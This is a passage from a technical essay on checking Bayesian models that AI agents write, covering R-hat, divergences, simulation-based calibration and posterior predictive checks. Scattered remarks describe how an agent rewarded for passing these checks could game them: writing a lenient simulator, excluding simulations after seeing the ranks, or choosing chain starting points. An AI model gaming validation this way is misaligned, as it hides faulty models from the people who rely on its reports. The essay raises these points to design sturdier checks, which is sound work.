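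| Bulk and tail ESS | Too few effectively independent draws | Above 400 |
| Divergences | The simulated path blows up | None |
| E-BFMI | Energy changes too slowly | Above 0.3 |

These thresholds remain current. A survey from November 2026, *Sampling the Funnel* by Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026), repeats both the 1.01 and the 0.3.

Automated systems can be more lenient. *Calibration, Not Compilation* runs two chains and accepts an R-hat of up to 1.05 and up to 15 divergences. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2026) applies seven checks to each program that a language model writes. Five are in the table, counting bulk and tail ESS separately, and the other two are on the estimate of predictive accuracy. A program counts as reliable if it passes any five, so it can have both divergences and a failing R-hat and still enter the final ranking.

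### The poorly explored program

The coaching-study program, where `tau` measures how much schools differ, shows what these diagnostics are good at. Leapfrog steps are stable only if they are shorter than 2/√κ, where κ is the curvature of the landscape (for a particle of mass one). In the direction of one school's effect the curvature is

κ = 1/tau² + 1/σ²,

where σ is the noise in that school's result, which is 10 in the example. As `tau` approaches zero, the curvature grows without limit.

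Suppose the step size is 1, which works well in most of the posterior, and `tau` is fixed at 0.1. A particle that starts at rest, 0.1 away from the bottom of the valley, is 4.9 away on the opposite side after one step and 480 away after two. The software records a divergence, rejects the proposal and leaves the particle where it was. The same instability occurs wherever `tau` is below 0.5, which has 8% prior probability. A much smaller step would be stable there, but the sampler would then need dozens of times as many steps to cross the wide part of the funnel.

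The non-centred version changes the curvature, which is 1 + tau²/σ² in the direction of `z[j]`, the rescaled school effect. The table gives the largest stable step for both versions.

| Program | tau = 0.1 | tau = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred, σ = 10 | 0.20 | 8.9 |
| Non-centred, σ = 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Centred, σ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Non-centred, σ = 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

With noisy data, the limit varies by a factor of about 45 in the centred program and hardly at all in the non-centred one. With precise data, the centred program has the advantage. Software can rescale parameters during warm-up, but that multiplies every value in a row by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida point out that neither version is adequate on its own when some groups have precise data and others don't.

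In practice the warnings are hard to miss. *Calibration, Not Compilation* reports a benchmark run in which a centred funnel had an R-hat of 1.15 and 104 divergences, between 6% and 9% of all draws. Vehtari and colleagues fitted the centred model to the original eight schools data, with four chains of 1,000 draws and deliberately cautious settings. They still got many divergences, mostly at small values of `tau`. The bulk ESS for `tau` was 67 and the tail ESS was 82. One chain never reached the lowest values, and another got stuck there for too long. The non-centred program, run with the same settings, had no divergences, every R-hat was below 1.01 and every ESS was above 400.

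Divergences matter most when the other diagnostics show no problem. If all four chains stay in the wide part of the funnel and miss the neck, they agree with one another, and R-hat can look fine. Reducing the step size fixes mild cases, according to Betancourt. In severe cases the divergences persist at any step size, and the modeller has to reparameterize the model or use stronger priors.

### The other five programs

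A constant bonus of ten points lowers the whole energy landscape by ten units. The slope is the same everywhere, so the particle follows the same path. The ten also cancels in the acceptance rule, which depends only on the difference between two energies, and in both sums of the E-BFMI formula. Given the same random seed, the programs with and without the bonus produce identical draws apart from rounding. Their sampler diagnostics are therefore identical too, so no threshold can separate the two programs.

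The helpline model uses the wrong distribution, and its posterior for the daily rate is too narrow. The sampler still reproduces that posterior accurately, because it is a single smooth hump, about the easiest shape for HMC. Most modelling errors also leave the posterior easy to sample, which is why sampler diagnostics alone detected only 6% of the faulty programs in the same benchmark.

**Double counting** reduces the standard deviation of the posterior for `mu` from 0.10 to 0.07, but the posterior is still a bell curve. The sampler settles on a slightly shorter step during warm-up, and all the sampler diagnostics pass.

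**Parameter bonus.** If the data include at least one head and one tail, the bonus changes the posterior but leaves it smooth and ordinary. After three heads and no tails, the bonus distorts the posterior much more, raising the probability that the coin lands heads more than 99.95% of the time from 0.2% to about 50%. This posterior still has a single peak on the scale the software uses for probabilities, so a sampler should have little trouble with it.

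**Leaked observation.** Run as written, this program may well fail for an accidental reason, which is that the software has to multiply zero by infinity to find the slope. An agent would probably fix the error by capping the infinite values at a large number. The repaired program has a smooth posterior for `k` and samples without warnings, but it still uses each flip to predict itself.

### Modes that no chain visits

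Some posteriors have several separate peaks, or *modes*, with almost no probability in between. A chain that starts near one mode may never cross to another. If four chains end up in different modes, R-hat is very large and ESS falls to about the number of modes found. If all four end up in the same mode, they agree with each other, so R-hat and ESS don't reveal that the chains missed the other modes.

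R-hat looks fine when all the chains end up in the same mode, even though the draws miss the rest of the posterior. With two equal modes and four chains, each equally likely to end up in either mode, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8. If one mode has 90% of the probability and chains land in the modes in that proportion, the chance that all four share a mode is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 chains. If the smaller mode has only 1% of the probability, it takes 299. In a guardrail like the proposed Scientist AI, that smaller mode could represent the only theory that predicts harm.

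These figures are only a rough guide, because where a chain ends up depends on its starting point and the shape of the posterior around it, and a mode that holds much of the probability can be reachable from only a small range of starting points. Disagreement between chains doesn't reveal the correct posterior either. If three chains settle in one mode and one in the other, the pooled draws split 75 to 25, whatever the true proportions are.

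R-hat is a better check when the chains start from widely scattered points. In *Nested R̂*, Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) prove for a simple Gaussian case that agreement between chains is evidence of low bias only if the starting points vary enough relative to their initial distance from the target. For posteriors with several modes, they argue that the usual problem is too few starting points rather than too narrow a spread. Whoever chooses the starting points therefore has some control over R-hat.

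### Local and nested R-hat

Two later versions of R-hat address other weaknesses. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) shows that even the improved statistic can miss a disagreement between chains. In its example, three chains follow an exponential distribution and the fourth follows a uniform distribution with the same mean and the same average distance from the median. About 14% of the fourth chain's draws are negative, which is impossible for the other three, but the standard R-hat stays near 1.

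Moins and colleagues compute their *local R-hat* by choosing a value x, replacing each draw with 1 if it is at most x and 0 otherwise, and applying the usual formula to the ones and zeros. In the long run, local R-hat equals 1 at every x only if all the chains have the same distribution. In the example, it is about 1.06 at x = 0. The largest value over all x summarizes the results, with a suggested threshold of 1.02 for four chains, or 1.03 if the software splits them in half. Moins and colleagues concede that such counterexamples may never arise in practice. More practically, an analyst who cares about one quantile can test convergence at that point.

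Nested R-hat is designed for graphics processors, which can run thousands of chains almost as quickly as one. Each chain can then be very short, but ordinary R-hat compares single chains, and the mean of a short chain is noisy even after perfect convergence. In one experiment by Margossian and colleagues, 512 chains reached the target accuracy after a single draw each, while ordinary R-hat could remain above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain. The nested version starts all the chains in a group from the same point, runs them independently, and compares the group averages. Averaging reduces the random noise in proportion to the size of the group, but if the chains still depend on their starting points, the groups disagree no matter how many chains they contain.

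Because parallel chains take little compute, it is also practical to try 29 or 299 starting points. But both statistics compare chains only with one another, so they can equal 1 even when every chain misses the same mode.

### What complexity theory rules out

Could a cleverer diagnostic settle the matter? Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, studied a deliberately easy version of the task. The diagnostic receives the complete rule by which the chain moves, its starting point, a planned run length t, and a correct guarantee that the chain converges within some longer time. It only has to separate clear cases. For instance, it must say yes if the chain is within 0.05 of its target distribution by step t and no if it is still more than 0.45 away, and for anything in between either answer will do. (Distance here is the largest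 difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.)

Even this problem, for a known starting point, is at least as hard as every problem in SZK (statistical zero knowledge), a class for which complexity theorists believe no general fast algorithm exists. With the tolerances above, the result applies once the guaranteed time is about 38 times the planned one. If the diagnostic must work for every possible starting point, the problem is coNP-hard, so a fast method would imply that P equals NP. Without a guaranteed time, and with run lengths that may be exponentially long, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder still.

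"Fast" here means in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the chain's description and with the guaranteed convergence time. This leaves enough time to run the chain until it has converged and collect reference draws. The hard part is comparing two distributions over a vast number of states using a manageable number of draws.

Under the standard assumptions, no fast procedure gives the right answer for every chain, whatever it measures and even with access to the program. The theorems don't rule out tests that catch many failures without certifying success, as R-hat and divergences do. They also don't rule out guarantees for particular families, such as posteriors with a single well-behaved peak. They concern the worst case over chains with finitely many states, so we can't infer from them how often R-hat will miss a failure in a Stan regression. An analyst who fits standard models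 can mostly ignore them. They are somewhat more relevant when an optimiser searches over arbitrary programs for ones that pass the tests.

### False alarms on correct models

Diagnostics also give false alarms. Moins and colleagues calculated how often their local R-hat exceeds 1.01 at a given point when four chains have fully converged. The rate is 57% at an ESS of 100, 4% at 400 and below 0.1% at 800. In a model with 100 unrelated parameters and an ESS of exactly 400 for each, at least one false alarm is almost certain, but running longer chains solves this problem.

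In a mixture model, R-hat can indicate a problem even when every chain makes the same predictions. Suppose a dataset contains two kinds of customer, and the program describes each kind with its own average. Nothing in the model determines which kind is number 1, so the posterior has two identical modes that differ only in the labels. If each of four chains is equally likely to settle in either mode, all four end up with the same labelling with probability 1/8, and R-hat indicates a problem in the other seven runs out of eight. A Bayesian neural network with ten interchangeable hidden units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings of those units.

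One remedy is to calculate R-hat for a quantity that doesn't depend on the labels. For models with many parameters, Moins and colleagues suggest the log posterior density, which is the same under every labelling. But it can also be the same in two modes that have the same shape and height but mean quite different things, so using it alone could hide a real disagreement between chains. The model's predictions are usually a safer choice.

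The sampler sometimes fails on a correct program, so a warning can be justified even when the model is right. *Calibration, Not Compilation* left mixtures and a small Bayesian neural network out of its main results because the sampler didn't converge even on the reference programs, and it therefore describes its 2% false-alarm rate as a lower bound. An agent that treats every warning as a fault in the model could stop all the warnings by replacing a correct two-part mixture with a single bell curve.

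## Simulation-based calibration, which tests the inference on simulated data

The double-counting program defines the wrong posterior, but it passes every sampler diagnostic because the sampler explores that posterior accurately. To catch the error, a tester needs cases where the right answer is known, and simulation-based calibration (SBC) generates many of them.

Testing a program on one simulated dataset isn't enough. Gelman and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) that a true value has a 5% chance of falling outside a 95% interval even when everything works. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues show in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) that a single test can be badly misleading. In a version of their example, `mu` has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, its true value is 0, and one measurement with noise variance 1 comes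 out at 3. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value is 2.1 standard deviations from the mean and the program looks broken. A faulty program that uses a variance of 10 for both the prior and the noise gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the true value is within one standard deviation and the program appears to work.

### The procedure and why it works

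1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model, using that value.
3. Fit the program to the simulated dataset and keep M posterior draws, spaced far enough apart in the chain to be nearly independent.
4. Count how many of the M draws are smaller than the value from step 1. This *rank* is a whole number from 0 to M.
5. Repeat all this N times and check that every rank comes up about equally often.

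A model with several parameters gets a separate set of ranks for each one.

The proof that the ranks are uniform takes one line of algebra and a short argument. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y).

The left side describes steps 1 and 2, which draw a parameter value and then a dataset. The right side draws the dataset first and then draws θ from the exact posterior for that dataset, which gives pairs with the same distribution. So for any given dataset, the true value is a draw from the posterior. If the program and sampler are correct, the M draws in step 3 come from that posterior too. All M + 1 values are then independent draws from one distribution, so the true value is equally likely to occupy any of the M + 1 positions. Since this holds for each dataset, it also holds across all of them.

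SBC doesn't require the exact posterior, so it works on models that have no formula for it. The simulator, the program and the sampler must be consistent with one another. If the ranks aren't uniform, at least one of the three is inconsistent with the others, but SBC doesn't identify which.

### How to read a rank histogram

Talts and colleagues recommend plotting the ranks as a histogram, because its shape shows what kind of error to look for. The table gives the percentage of true values in each fifth of the ranks for three simple errors in a normal posterior.

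| Computed posterior | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Flat |
| Too narrow (two-thirds of the correct width) | 29 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 29 | ∪ |
| Too wide (1.5 times the correct width) | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 | ∩ |
| Too high (by half a standard deviation) | 37 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 9 | Slopes down |

If the posterior draws are too high, few of them lie below the true value, so the true value gets a low rank.

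Spikes at both ends can also appear when the inference is correct, because correlated MCMC draws cluster and the true value often falls outside the cluster. Talts and colleagues therefore thin each chain according to its effective sample size before ranking. They also suggest about 20 simulations per bar, with a shaded band that shows how much the bars should vary by chance. To detect small deviations, they plot the cumulative distribution of the ranks instead.

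### From quantiles to ranks

The idea goes back to a similar test that Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed in 2006 in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*. For each simulated dataset, they computed the posterior probability that the parameter was below its true value. With exact inference, this quantile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They converted the quantiles to a normal scale and applied a standard significance test.

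The blog post *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018) explains that the result holds only for continuous distributions and exactly computed quantiles. Software that returns M draws can only estimate a quantile, and the estimate takes one of M + 1 values. Two of these values are 0 and 1, which become minus and plus infinity when converted to a normal scale. When Talts and colleagues tried the 2006 procedure on a linear regression that Stan fits very accurately, it indicated serious problems. Using whole-number ranks instead of estimated quantiles avoids this problem, because the ranks are exactly uniform for any M.

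*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) extends SBC to discrete parameters by breaking ties at random. It also fixes SBC's best-known weakness by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters.

### Double counting in numbers

Suppose we use the normal model again, with a prior variance of 1 and one measurement y with noise variance 1, but the program counts the measurement twice. Precisions (one over the variance) add, so the program reports a posterior precision of 1 + 2 = 3, or a variance of 1/3, and a posterior mean of 2y/3. The correct posterior variance is 1/2, and the correct mean is y/2.

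Write the measurement as y = `mu` + e, where e is the noise. The error of the reported mean is then

2y/3 − mu = −mu/3 + 2e/3,

and its average square over the simulations is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. The program reports a variance of 1/3, so its actual squared error is 5/3 times as large as it claims. Its 90% intervals extend 0.95 either side of the mean, whereas the typical error is 0.75, so they contain the true value only about 80% of the time. The rank histogram has a ∪ shape, with 16% of true values in each of the outermost tenths instead of 10%.

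This error is large enough that, with only 100 simulations, a test for 90% coverage at the 5% significance level detects it nearly nine times in ten. The double-counting program from the set of six, which has a noise level of 0.1, has slightly worse coverage, at 76%, because its data outweigh the prior.

But SBC tests only the program, so it can miss errors in the real dataset. If a careless merge has duplicated every row of the real table, the ranks are still uniform, because the program is correct and the simulated tables have no duplicates. The posterior for the real data is then overconfident in the same way. SBC would catch this only if the simulated data passed through the same merging code as the real data.

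### The other five programs

A **constant bonus** doesn't change the sampler's draws, so the ranks are the same as they would be without it. No test quantity can detect the bonus, because the posterior is correct.

Whether SBC detects the **parameter bonus** depends on the simulator. If the simulator draws `p` from the uniform prior that the program states and flips the coin three times, half of the simulated datasets are all heads or all tails. For these, the program puts far too much probability on values of `p` near 0 or 1. The true value falls in the lowest tenth of the ranks about 21% of the time and in the highest tenth another 21%, which SBC detects easily. Talts and colleagues get the same ∪-shaped rank histogram by simulating regression slopes from a prior ten times as wide as the program's.

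If the simulator includes the bonus, it draws `p` from the tilted prior, which is the uniform prior multiplied by the bonus and rescaled. Two-thirds of the coins it draws land the same way more than 99% of the time. The program's posterior is exactly right for coins drawn from this prior, so the ranks are uniform. This isn't necessarily cheating, since an added term can be a legitimate way to write a prior. A tester who relies on PyMC's forward simulation, which ignores such terms, would use the uniform prior and detect the bonus. An agent that writes its own simulator could use either prior.

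The **leaked observation** has no natural simulator, because you would have to invent each flip before the program could simulate it. An agent could draw `k` from its prior, flip a fair coin for the data and use this as the simulator. The ranks would then be uniform, because the posterior for `k` equals its prior. A tester who worked from the task description would draw an ordinary probability of heads, simulate flips and rank that probability among the program's values of `p[i]`. Those values are always 0 or 1, so the true probability would rank either lowest or highest in every simulation.

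The program with the **wrong distribution** passes SBC because its simulator generates Poisson counts, and the test never uses the helpline's over-dispersed calls. If the simulator included the extra variance, 90% intervals would cover the true rate only about 59% of the time, but anyone who knew to add it could have corrected the program itself. Such errors are common, which helps explain why SBC alone detected only about 5% of faulty programs in the *Calibration, Not Compilation* benchmark.

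The **poorly explored posterior** is one of the failures SBC was designed to detect. Talts and colleagues ran SBC on the centred program for the eight schools data, using 10,000 simulated datasets. The ranks showed that the sampler's values for `tau`, the variation between schools, were too large on average, as expected if the sampler rarely enters the neck of the funnel. The ranks for the non-centred program showed no deviation. The sampler diagnostics had already given a warning with a ten-thousandth of the computation. SBC is more valuable with samplers that don't produce divergences, and it also shows the direction of the bias, which R-hat doesn't.

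### A posterior that ignores the data

If an agent accidentally deletes the line that connects the parameters to the data, the program still runs, but its posterior is the prior. This degenerate model still passes SBC for every parameter because the true value and the M draws all come from the prior, so all M + 1 values have the same distribution.

When the simulated data are high, the true value tends to be high too, so it ranks too high among draws that don't depend on the data. When the data are low, it ranks too low. These errors cancel across simulations, so the ranks are perfectly uniform overall. Modrák and colleagues cite several papers that treated this as an inherent limit of SBC.

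They show that the limit comes from ranking only parameters. The proof that the ranks are uniform fixes the dataset before comparing the M + 1 values, so it also applies to any number computed from the parameters and the data together. The most useful such number is the *joint likelihood*, the probability of the whole simulated dataset at a given parameter value. In step 4, the tester computes the joint likelihood for the true value and for each posterior draw, then ranks those numbers.

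If the inference returns the prior as the posterior, the true value should usually have a higher likelihood than the draws, because it produced the data and the draws don't depend on the data. In the normal model with one measurement, the true value has a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the correct posterior. Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two parameters and three observations. The likelihood ranks were clearly wrong after a handful of simulations, while the parameter ranks still looked fine.

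Running SBC on the joint likelihood also reveals subtler faults. In another experiment, the posterior was correct for each parameter separately but missed the correlation between the parameters. The parameters passed SBC, and the joint likelihood was the first quantity to show a serious problem.

For any wrong posterior, some test quantity can in principle expose the error. Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one always does, but calculating this ratio requires the correct posterior, which would make the test unnecessary. The joint likelihood is a practical substitute because it contributes a large part of the ratio.

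Checking the likelihood in SBC sometimes works poorly. One example comes from a Stan forum discussion about a set of ordered proportions that add up to one. To define them in Stan, the modeller has to transform simpler parameters and correct the density for the transformation. One version of the code had an exponent of K − 1 where it should have had K. The resulting posterior was "not completely wrong, just somewhat biased", and the chains nearly always converged. SBC detected the error fairly quickly through the first proportion and the prior density, but only slowly through the likelihood, because the mistake affected the prior.

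The joint likelihood also doesn't help if the simulator has the same fault as the program. If an agent's simulator produces data that don't depend on the parameters, the correct posterior is the prior. With the leaking program and its invented flips, every value of `k` has a likelihood of 1. The likelihoods are therefore all tied, and the procedure breaks ties at random, so the ranks are uniform.

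### How many simulations, and what they miss

SBC takes a lot of computation because every simulation requires a complete fit. Suppose one fit takes four chains of one minute each. The table shows the computing time for different numbers of simulations and how much they reveal.

| Simulations | Processor time | Standard error of the coverage of a 90% interval | Chance of including a dataset of a type that makes up 1% of the total |
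|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 hours | 6.7 points | 18% |
| 100 | 6.7 hours | 3.0 points | 63% |
| 1,000 | 67 hours | 0.9 points | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 667 hours | 0.3 points | Over 99.9% |

The fits don't depend on one another, so a machine with 64 processor cores finishes 1,000 of them in about an hour. That is reasonable for a model that someone intends to publish, but an agent that tries 50 programs would need more than two days to test them all this way. Talts and colleagues note that even a few simulations catch gross errors, so it makes sense to run perhaps 20 on each candidate and 1,000 on the one the agent submits.

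A small number of simulations leaves a lot of room for error, though. In *Simulation based calibration checking workflow*, Modrák (2022) models droppings left by two animal subspecies. After several repairs, the histograms from eight usable simulations looked fine, but the same results were compatible with a 90% interval that contained the true value anywhere from 40% to 93% of the time.

Even 1,000 simulations can miss a mistake. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior that ignored the first data point in each dataset, as a program might if its loop started at the wrong index. With three data points, checking the joint likelihood revealed the error reliably after about 20 simulations. With 20 data points, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000, because a posterior based on 19 of them is nearly right. Checking the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error much sooner,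 but you would have to suspect that point to test it. Adding many test quantities also increases the chance of a false alarm.

They also constructed a posterior whose errors cancel across datasets, so that each parameter passes. The joint likelihood eventually detected the problem, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in every case. They regard such cases as contrived and unlikely to arise from an accidental bug. This is probably true of people's mistakes, but it is less reassuring when an optimiser is rewarded for passing SBC.

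Whoever runs the check also has some discretion over which simulations to count. In Modrák's example, 30 of 100 fits had divergences, mostly because the simulator sometimes gave both subspecies nearly the same average, and he left those fits out. Dropping simulations is legitimate if the decision depends only on the simulated data and not on the hidden true values, but the result then applies only to the kinds of dataset that remain. An agent that chose which simulations to exclude after looking at the ranks could make almost any program pass.

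### Calibration at the observed data

SBC checks calibration on average over many datasets simulated from the model and its prior, but an analyst usually wants to know whether the sampler works on one particular dataset. The sampler may fail on data like the analyst's without visibly affecting the SBC histogram, because too few of the simulated datasets are similar. SBC may also reveal failures that don't matter for the analysis, because they occur only on unrealistic datasets that a vague prior allows.

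Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, start the simulations from the posterior instead of the prior:

1. Fit the program to the real data and draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Simulate a new dataset from that value.
3. Fit the program to the real and simulated data together.
4. Rank the value from step 1 among the new posterior draws, and repeat.

This works because Bayes' rule can take in data in stages. The posterior given the real data acts as the prior for the simulated data, so the earlier proof applies with the real data held fixed. The double-counting program fails this version too: with one real and one simulated measurement, each counted twice, its 90% intervals contain the parameter value that generated the simulated data only about 84% of the time.

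The clearest demonstration uses a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, much like the coaching-study program. Säilynoja and colleagues ran ordinary SBC 500 times on both the centred and the non-centred versions, and neither showed a problem. Then they ran posterior SBC on two datasets. The non-centred version was miscalibrated on the dataset where the groups differed a lot and the noise was small, and the centred version overestimated the variation between groups on the one where they hardly differed and the noise was large. So either program could pass ordinary SBC and still give biased answers for the data at hand. However, Stan had issued warnings in these cases, so posterior SBC mainly added the size and direction of the bias.

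Posterior SBC can also find no problem where ordinary SBC indicates one, as it did for a model of hare and lynx populations when run on the historical records. Many datasets simulated from the prior looked nothing like real population cycles and were slow to fit. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 rounds, while posterior SBC took only 2.5 hours for 500. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a different remedy, which is to add a small portion of real or simulated data to a vague prior so that it generates fewer absurd datasets.

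Posterior SBC may matter most for neural networks trained to produce a posterior directly from a dataset. R-hat and divergences don't apply to these networks. Once trained, they give an answer almost instantly, so SBC takes only seconds. In a test on brain recordings from a decision-making experiment, ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results for two such networks, but posterior SBC on the real recordings showed that one network's posterior was badly wrong for a parameter describing how quickly people take in what they see.

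Säilynoja and colleagues call a pass necessary but not sufficient. They think a biased sampler is very unlikely to stay consistent with itself as more data arrive, but this can happen when the sampler misses a mode. Suppose the posterior has two separate modes and every chain settles in the first. Step 1 then draws only from the first mode, the simulated data favour that mode, and the second fit stays there too. The ranks are uniform because the sampler behaves as it should for a model without the second mode. Ordinary SBC could catch this because it sometimes draws the true value from the region the sampler never visits.

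A wrong distribution still passes as well. Posterior SBC conditions on the real data, but it never asks whether the simulated data resemble them.

### Agents that write the sampler too

An agent that uses Stan or PyMC writes the model and leaves the sampling to a widely used library. Some agents now write the inference code as well. A sampler with a mistake in its update rule can converge to the wrong distribution, and R-hat does not detect this because the chains agree with one another. SBC is well suited to finding such errors because it compares the draws with known true values.

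AI4BayesCode, which writes its samplers in C++, reduces the risk by building most of each sampler from ready-made components. It then tests the sampler in three stages. The code must compile, then pass more than twenty checks for typical mistakes, such as confusing a variance with a standard deviation. Finally, the system runs two chains on one simulated dataset and examines R-hat, effective sample size and predictive summaries. If any stage fails, the agent revises the code, by default up to five times.

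These checks reject many samplers. When Zou and colleagues switched off the second and third stages during generation and applied them afterwards, 43 of 80 samplers passed the second stage, and 28 of those passed the third. It isn't clear how many of the other 52 gave wrong posteriors, because only the samplers that passed were compared with trusted ones.

A single simulated dataset can't establish calibration, for the reasons given above. The evaluation of the finished system is much stronger. For each of 136 models, Zou and colleagues generated one sampler and ran it on 100 simulated datasets. For all but three of the models, they also ran a trusted sampler on the same data and computed R-hat between the two, so a value near 1 meant that the new sampler agreed with the trusted one, not just with itself. The median R-hat was at most 1.01 for nearly every model. They also report that, for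 most models, 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. This coverage check resembles SBC, but exact calibration is guaranteed only if the simulations draw their parameters from the prior.

So the system seems to work well on models for which a trusted sampler already exists. A user with a new model gets the three stages of checks but no comparison with a trusted sampler. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that validation can miss silent errors, and they recommend checking a sampler against an established system, where feasible, before using it for confirmatory work. The user could also run SBC on the sampler, which is often practical because these samplers are generally fast.

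Alchemize, a tool from the company PyMC Labs, uses a language model to translate statistical models between languages, for instance from Stan to PyMC or from PyMC to faster code in Rust. According to the project page, *Transalchemy*, the tool first records the original program's log density and its gradient (the slope that HMC follows) at a set of parameter values. The agent then writes a translation, computes the same numbers from it and revises it until the two sets match. For a small hierarchical model with 12 parameters, the first attempt had wrong gradients and the second was correct. PyMC Labs used the method to translate all 120 models in posteriordb, a public collection.

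Where a trusted original exists, this is a far cheaper test than SBC. It takes a few evaluations of a formula instead of hundreds of fits, and it can detect small errors that would take thousands of simulations to show up in a histogram. If a translation added a parameter bonus that the original lacked, the two log densities would differ by 1.4 at `p` = 0.5 and by 2.4 at `p` = 0.9. It would even detect a constant bonus, which SBC can't, provided that the comparison includes constants. (Gradients alone would miss it.)

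A commenter on Bob's post about the tool notes that the comparison covers only the points tested. It would miss a term that applies only in a narrow range of `p` if no test point fell within that range. The comparison also can't detect errors in the original program, so a faithful translation of any of the six example programs would pass.

The discussion under the post also mentions a possible next step, in which the user describes the model in words and there is no PyMC program to provide reference values. A simulator could replace them, and it is often easier to write than the model code. For the ordered proportions, simulating correct data took little more than sorting random numbers, while the Stan code needed the correction that one version got wrong.

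## Posterior predictive checks and held-out scores, which test the model on real data

The Poisson model of the helpline has passed every test so far because none compared its predictions with the real calls. A posterior predictive check (PPC) compares the real calls with data simulated from the fitted model. A held-out score measures how much probability the fitted model gives to data not used to fit it.

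### How a posterior predictive check works

The check relies on replicated data. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe these as the data you would expect if you repeated today's experiment tomorrow and the unknown parameters kept the same values. The posterior draws from the original fit are enough to simulate them:

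1. Choose a test statistic T and compute it for the real data y.
2. Take one posterior draw of the parameters and simulate a dataset y_rep of the same size from it.
3. Compute T(y_rep).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the draws, and count how often T(y_rep) is at least as large as T(y).

The resulting proportion estimates the *posterior predictive p-value*,

p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y ),

which Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, defined formally. A value near 0 means that the model almost never produces a T as large as the real one, and a value near 1 means that it almost never produces one as small.

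Suppose the helpline's log covers 50 days, with an average of 5 calls a day and a variance of 15. (The long-run variance in the earlier example was 20, but the variance differs a lot between 50-day samples.) The table shows four checks on the fitted Poisson model.

| Test statistic | Real data | Simulated data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5, give or take 0.45 | About 0.5 |
| Variance | 15 | 5, give or take 1.1 | Below one in a million |
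| Days without calls | 5 | 0.35 on average | About 0.0001 |
| Calls on the busiest day | 18 | Usually 9 to 13 | About 0.0004 |

The real variance is nine standard deviations above the simulated average, so none of 4,000 simulated datasets would come close to it. The result also suggests using a negative binomial distribution instead. *Calibration, Not Compilation* uses the same four statistics, except that the standard deviation replaces the variance, and rejects a program if any p-value is below 0.01 or above 0.99.

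Gelman and colleagues call a test statistic a *discrepancy* when it also depends on the parameters. A common choice is the sum of the squared differences between the data points and their expected values, each divided by the data point's variance. One of their examples is a brain scan with Poisson counts in 22,464 detector bins. A correct model should give a total below about 23,000. The fitted model gave about 30,000, which was high enough to reject it without a simulation. But a revised model with a total of 22,000 would have been hard to judge, because fitting an entire image to the counts lowers the total by an unknown amount. Simulated data provide a reference distribution for such cases.

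### Using the data twice

The Poisson model was almost certain to pass the check on the helpline's mean, because fitting had already set its only parameter to match the average number of calls. This is *double use of the data*, the problem of using the same observations to fit and test a model.

The extreme case is a normal model with a flat prior for its mean and a known noise level σ. After n measurements with average ȳ, the posterior for the mean is centred on ȳ with variance σ²/n. Simulating n new measurements adds the same variance again, so

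average of y_rep ~ normal(ȳ, variance 2σ²/n).

Half of this distribution lies above ȳ, so the p-value is 0.5 for every possible dataset.

An informative prior reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With one measurement and a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise, a correct model gets a p-value below 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time, instead of 5%. The variance check on the helpline is much less affected, because the Poisson model has no separate parameter that could adjust to fit the extra spread.

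Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Bayarri and Berger criticised these p-values in 2000 because they aren't uniformly distributed when the model is correct, so a p-value of 0.2 may be far more surprising than it looks. In the same year, Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura proposed adjusted versions that are uniform in large samples.

In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) replies that the p-value is an ordinary probability and needs no adjustment. If it is 0.4 and the model is right, there is a 40% chance that tomorrow's T will exceed today's. In one example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the prior for the mean is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, and the single measurement is 500, five prior standard deviations from 0. The p-value is still 0.486, whereas an adjusted p-value would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Gelman prefers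 the unadjusted one because the posterior is centred on 499.95 and describes the mean well. In a blog post, *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman (2014) traces the dispute to a difference in goals, between rejecting wrong models at a fixed rate and exploring how a model misfits.

That defence works for someone who only wants the posterior, but it is weaker for agents that rank models by marginal likelihood. Gelman's paper says that a misfitting prior would matter for such comparisons. In the example, widening the prior's standard deviation from 100 to 500 leaves the posterior almost unchanged but raises the log marginal likelihood by about 10 nats. An ordinary PPC would not show that the first model's score was so sensitive to its prior.

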